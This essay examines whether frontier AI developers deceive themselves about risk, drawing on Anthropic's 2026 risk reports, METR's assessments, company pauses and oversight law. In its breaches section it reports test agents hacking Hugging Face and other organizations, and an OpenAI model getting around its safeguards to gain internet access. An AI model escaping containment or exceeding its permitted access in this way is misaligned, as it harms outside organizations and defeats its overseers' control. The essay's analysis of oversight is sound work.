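| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | The report did not adequately support this |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | The risk was low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

A company protecting a comforting belief would be slow to raise its risk ratings, and Anthropic raised some of its own. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it moved its rating for misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and raised its earlier rating for that risk.

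Less reassuringly, the August report also says that Anthropic's best tests of research ability had become too easy for its models, so a high score no longer helped to separate a dangerous model from a safe one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company conceded several of his objections without changing its conclusions. If so, Anthropic may have held unwelcome points to a stricter standard than welcome ones, though it could also have reasonably judged the objections too small to matter.

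The clearest difference between what Anthropic knew and what it announced is in its estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version of the August report, the company acknowledged that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

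The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. This omission matters if the early-warning threshold is close to two, as METR's conclusion suggests. If the company thought there was a 40 percent chance that it had crossed the threshold, and reacting too late would be four times as bad as reacting too early, it should react even though it probably had not crossed it. Under those assumptions, any chance above 20 percent would justify reacting.

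The people who wrote the private version weren't deceiving themselves about this doubt, because they wrote it down. They also showed it to METR, so they probably weren't trying to hide it. But anyone who read only the public version would have been more confident than they were. If the company planned its safeguards around "not yet", it would resemble the company whose safety board kept the reviewers' objections on file and sold the product anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether it planned them that way.

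Later estimates were higher. Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and at 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. In November, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the factor was 1.9, partly because METR included unreleased models.

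Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of bias, since a forecaster who expects her next figure to be higher should raise the current one. But the true speedup was probably increasing too, and the estimates did not all use the same data. People with no stake in the company also guessed too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. They had seen less of the evidence than Anthropic had, but their mistake suggests that people could underestimate the speedup without a motive to do so.

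Anthropic also had a reason to estimate low, because it had a threshold to stay under, and a reason to boast, because it was about to sell shares. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called such polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had also given little weight to a staff survey in the February report, where the conclusion was reassuring. Discounting staff opinion in both cases is a consistent standard, which a self-deceiver would lack.

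Anthropic has also used its own models as judges. In September it announced that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and noted that its models had made the ratings. The ratings are not an independent check, just as the convictions Rod Ismay cited were not an independent check on Horizon. Still, it isn't clear which way a model would err in grading its own contribution, and a company worried about its thresholds would not obviously want to see a rapid rise.

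### Breaches in the files

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published reports on the incident in August. METR described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated, so OpenAI had been relying on a false belief about its own tests.

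Other developers then reported similar mistakes. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organizations, in tests going back to April. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic had therefore held evidence of failed containment for about three months, apparently without anyone recognizing it. That looks more like ignorance than self-deception, unless someone had avoided searching the records for fear of what they would find. Anthropic also searched the records within days of OpenAI's announcement and published what it found. Google's case depends on when its managers learned of the breaches. If they knew before the newspaper asked, they were keeping quiet about something they believed rather than deceiving themselves.

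All of these errors made the tests seem safer than they were, which could reflect wishful thinking or just the way such errors are discovered. If a test environment is more secure than its builders think, nothing escapes and nobody investigates, so the known errors would all be in one direction even if the builders were unbiased.

A repeated failure is stronger evidence of self-deception than a first one, because the developers have had a warning. In September, another OpenAI model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. By then the company knew that its containment could fail. But it was also watching more closely, and may have caught something it would have missed in the spring.

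### Warnings that changed decisions

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that after the September incident, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models and later said the pause had hurt its competitive position. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. At least once, then, unwelcome news at OpenAI reached the people in charge and changed what they did. By contrast, Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers in about half an hour on the night before the Challenger launch.

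On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models. The company therefore moved the first stage of training from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, had paused the general release of new frontier models, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

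Nine months after giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic chose to slow down alone, though it was free to change its mind. If it keeps to this decision, its next model will have to wait for evidence that it is safe to proceed. NASA's managers did the reverse before the Challenger launch, when they asked engineers to prove that the seals would fail.

Developers have also published evidence against their own methods. In November, Anthropic argued in a paper that testing a model with single questions may not reveal how it behaves in a long conversation. Barkett and colleagues took one of their best examples from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. Publishing bad news suggests that a developer isn't hiding it from itself, although companies under investigation sometimes publish what would come out anyway.

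In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies not to punish people who warn the public about AI risks. Researchers at Anthropic were among those who warned in 2026 that self-improving AI could escape human control. Barkett and colleagues think such accounts support their theory, because several former employees describe standards slipping while nothing visibly went wrong. But staff who resign in protest are not a fair sample of employees. Cancelled releases are also a biased sample of a company's decisions, because the public rarely hears about warnings that managers overruled.

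### Doubt, a gamble or advertising

Honest uncertainty explains much of the disagreement about how fast AI is speeding up research. METR estimated a speedup factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. But uncertainty doesn't explain why the public version of the August report sounded more confident than the private one.

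Decisions about speed look more like a knowing gamble than self-deception. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build the next, although he recommended 60 to 90 days, so he evidently knows that his company is doing less than he thinks wise. He also wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

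AI developers could each have reason to stay in a race they consider dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers all think racing one another carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would fall only to 9 percent if one of them dropped out. Each might decide that the benefits of staying are worth the extra percentage point. If all five stopped, the chance might fall almost to zero. None of them is deceived about the danger, but each relies on the belief that the others won't stop.

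The belief that competitors would refuse to slow down is convenient for any developer that wants to continue. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chip company Nvidia did not. Expressing support commits a company to little, so it doesn't prove that the others would have slowed down, and no American promise would bind Chinese developers. A company could be deceiving itself if it assumes its competitors would refuse and never asks them because it doesn't want to stop. If it had offered to slow down and been refused, it would have evidence for its belief.

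The personal stakes of staff at frontier AI developers can't settle whether they are deceiving themselves about the risks. They would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, so they probably don't think one is imminent. But many of them also stand to become rich, and a person may accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for wealth.

The third explanation is marketing. Barkett and colleagues observe that talking about safety is part of some developers' commercial identity, and a warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises it. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19. The share price rose 15.9 percent when Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the company also announced a cryptography result that day, so the rise may have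 had little to do with safety.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, the delay set Anthropic back too much to be mere publicity. Outsiders can't check whether it would have been ready, but they can see that Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in its safeguards, which would be an odd thing to disclose for publicity.

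Frontier AI developers' decisions about speed look most like a gamble they know they are taking, and much of the error in their risk estimates comes from honest uncertainty. Self-deception is most plausible where a company treats a doubtful claim as settled and that claim allows it to continue development. Examples are the claims that it is still below its own risk threshold and that no other company would stop.

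### Who could check

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who can read internal files could find evidence that a company holds but isn't using. METR's November assessment was a separate project, but it shows how such access might work. METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data, interviewed staff, and published a conclusion that the company had not publicly drawn.

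Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could increase the danger by helping others go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but when safety and commercial interests both favor secrecy, an outsider can't tell which one led to it.

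METR is also not fully independent. It takes no payment for this work, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers give it access and free use of their models, which they could withdraw. So far this hasn't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic's assessments, as it did in both May and November. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but according to thezvi it did not do so for the August report.

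Whistleblower protections help most when staff know something that their company is ignoring. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90 percent on whistleblower protection because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that would stop employees from criticizing its safety. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it had a policy but did not promise to prevent retaliation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report serious dangers. But if everyone sincerely believes that a model is safe, nobody will have anything to report. Legal protection also doesn't help when employees expect a report to change nothing.

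SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, which is tiny compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised. The law gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises, because a company that says it "may" do something can hardly break that promise.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, three of the things Stelling and colleagues found missing. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could stop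 companies from justifying each step by pointing to one another. But if the developers control the body, its standards may drift along with their own, as the FAA's did when it relied on Boeing's employees.

California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety measures, and Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals, which the Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) summarizes. Anthropic suggested that a state-run fund pay for independent evaluators, so that they would not depend on the companies they assess. It also proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model if an independent review confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI wanted to separate technical assessments of a model's safety from annual audits of whether a company follows its rules.

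Separating compliance audits from technical assessments is useful because a compliance audit can miss the most important failure. An auditor examining the safety board that voted item by item would find that everyone had followed the procedure, even though every reviewer thought the product was unsafe. A technical assessor would examine the product itself but have to work quickly. On November 5, METR published its review of Anthropic's August report, but Anthropic had finished training three newer models by the end of October.
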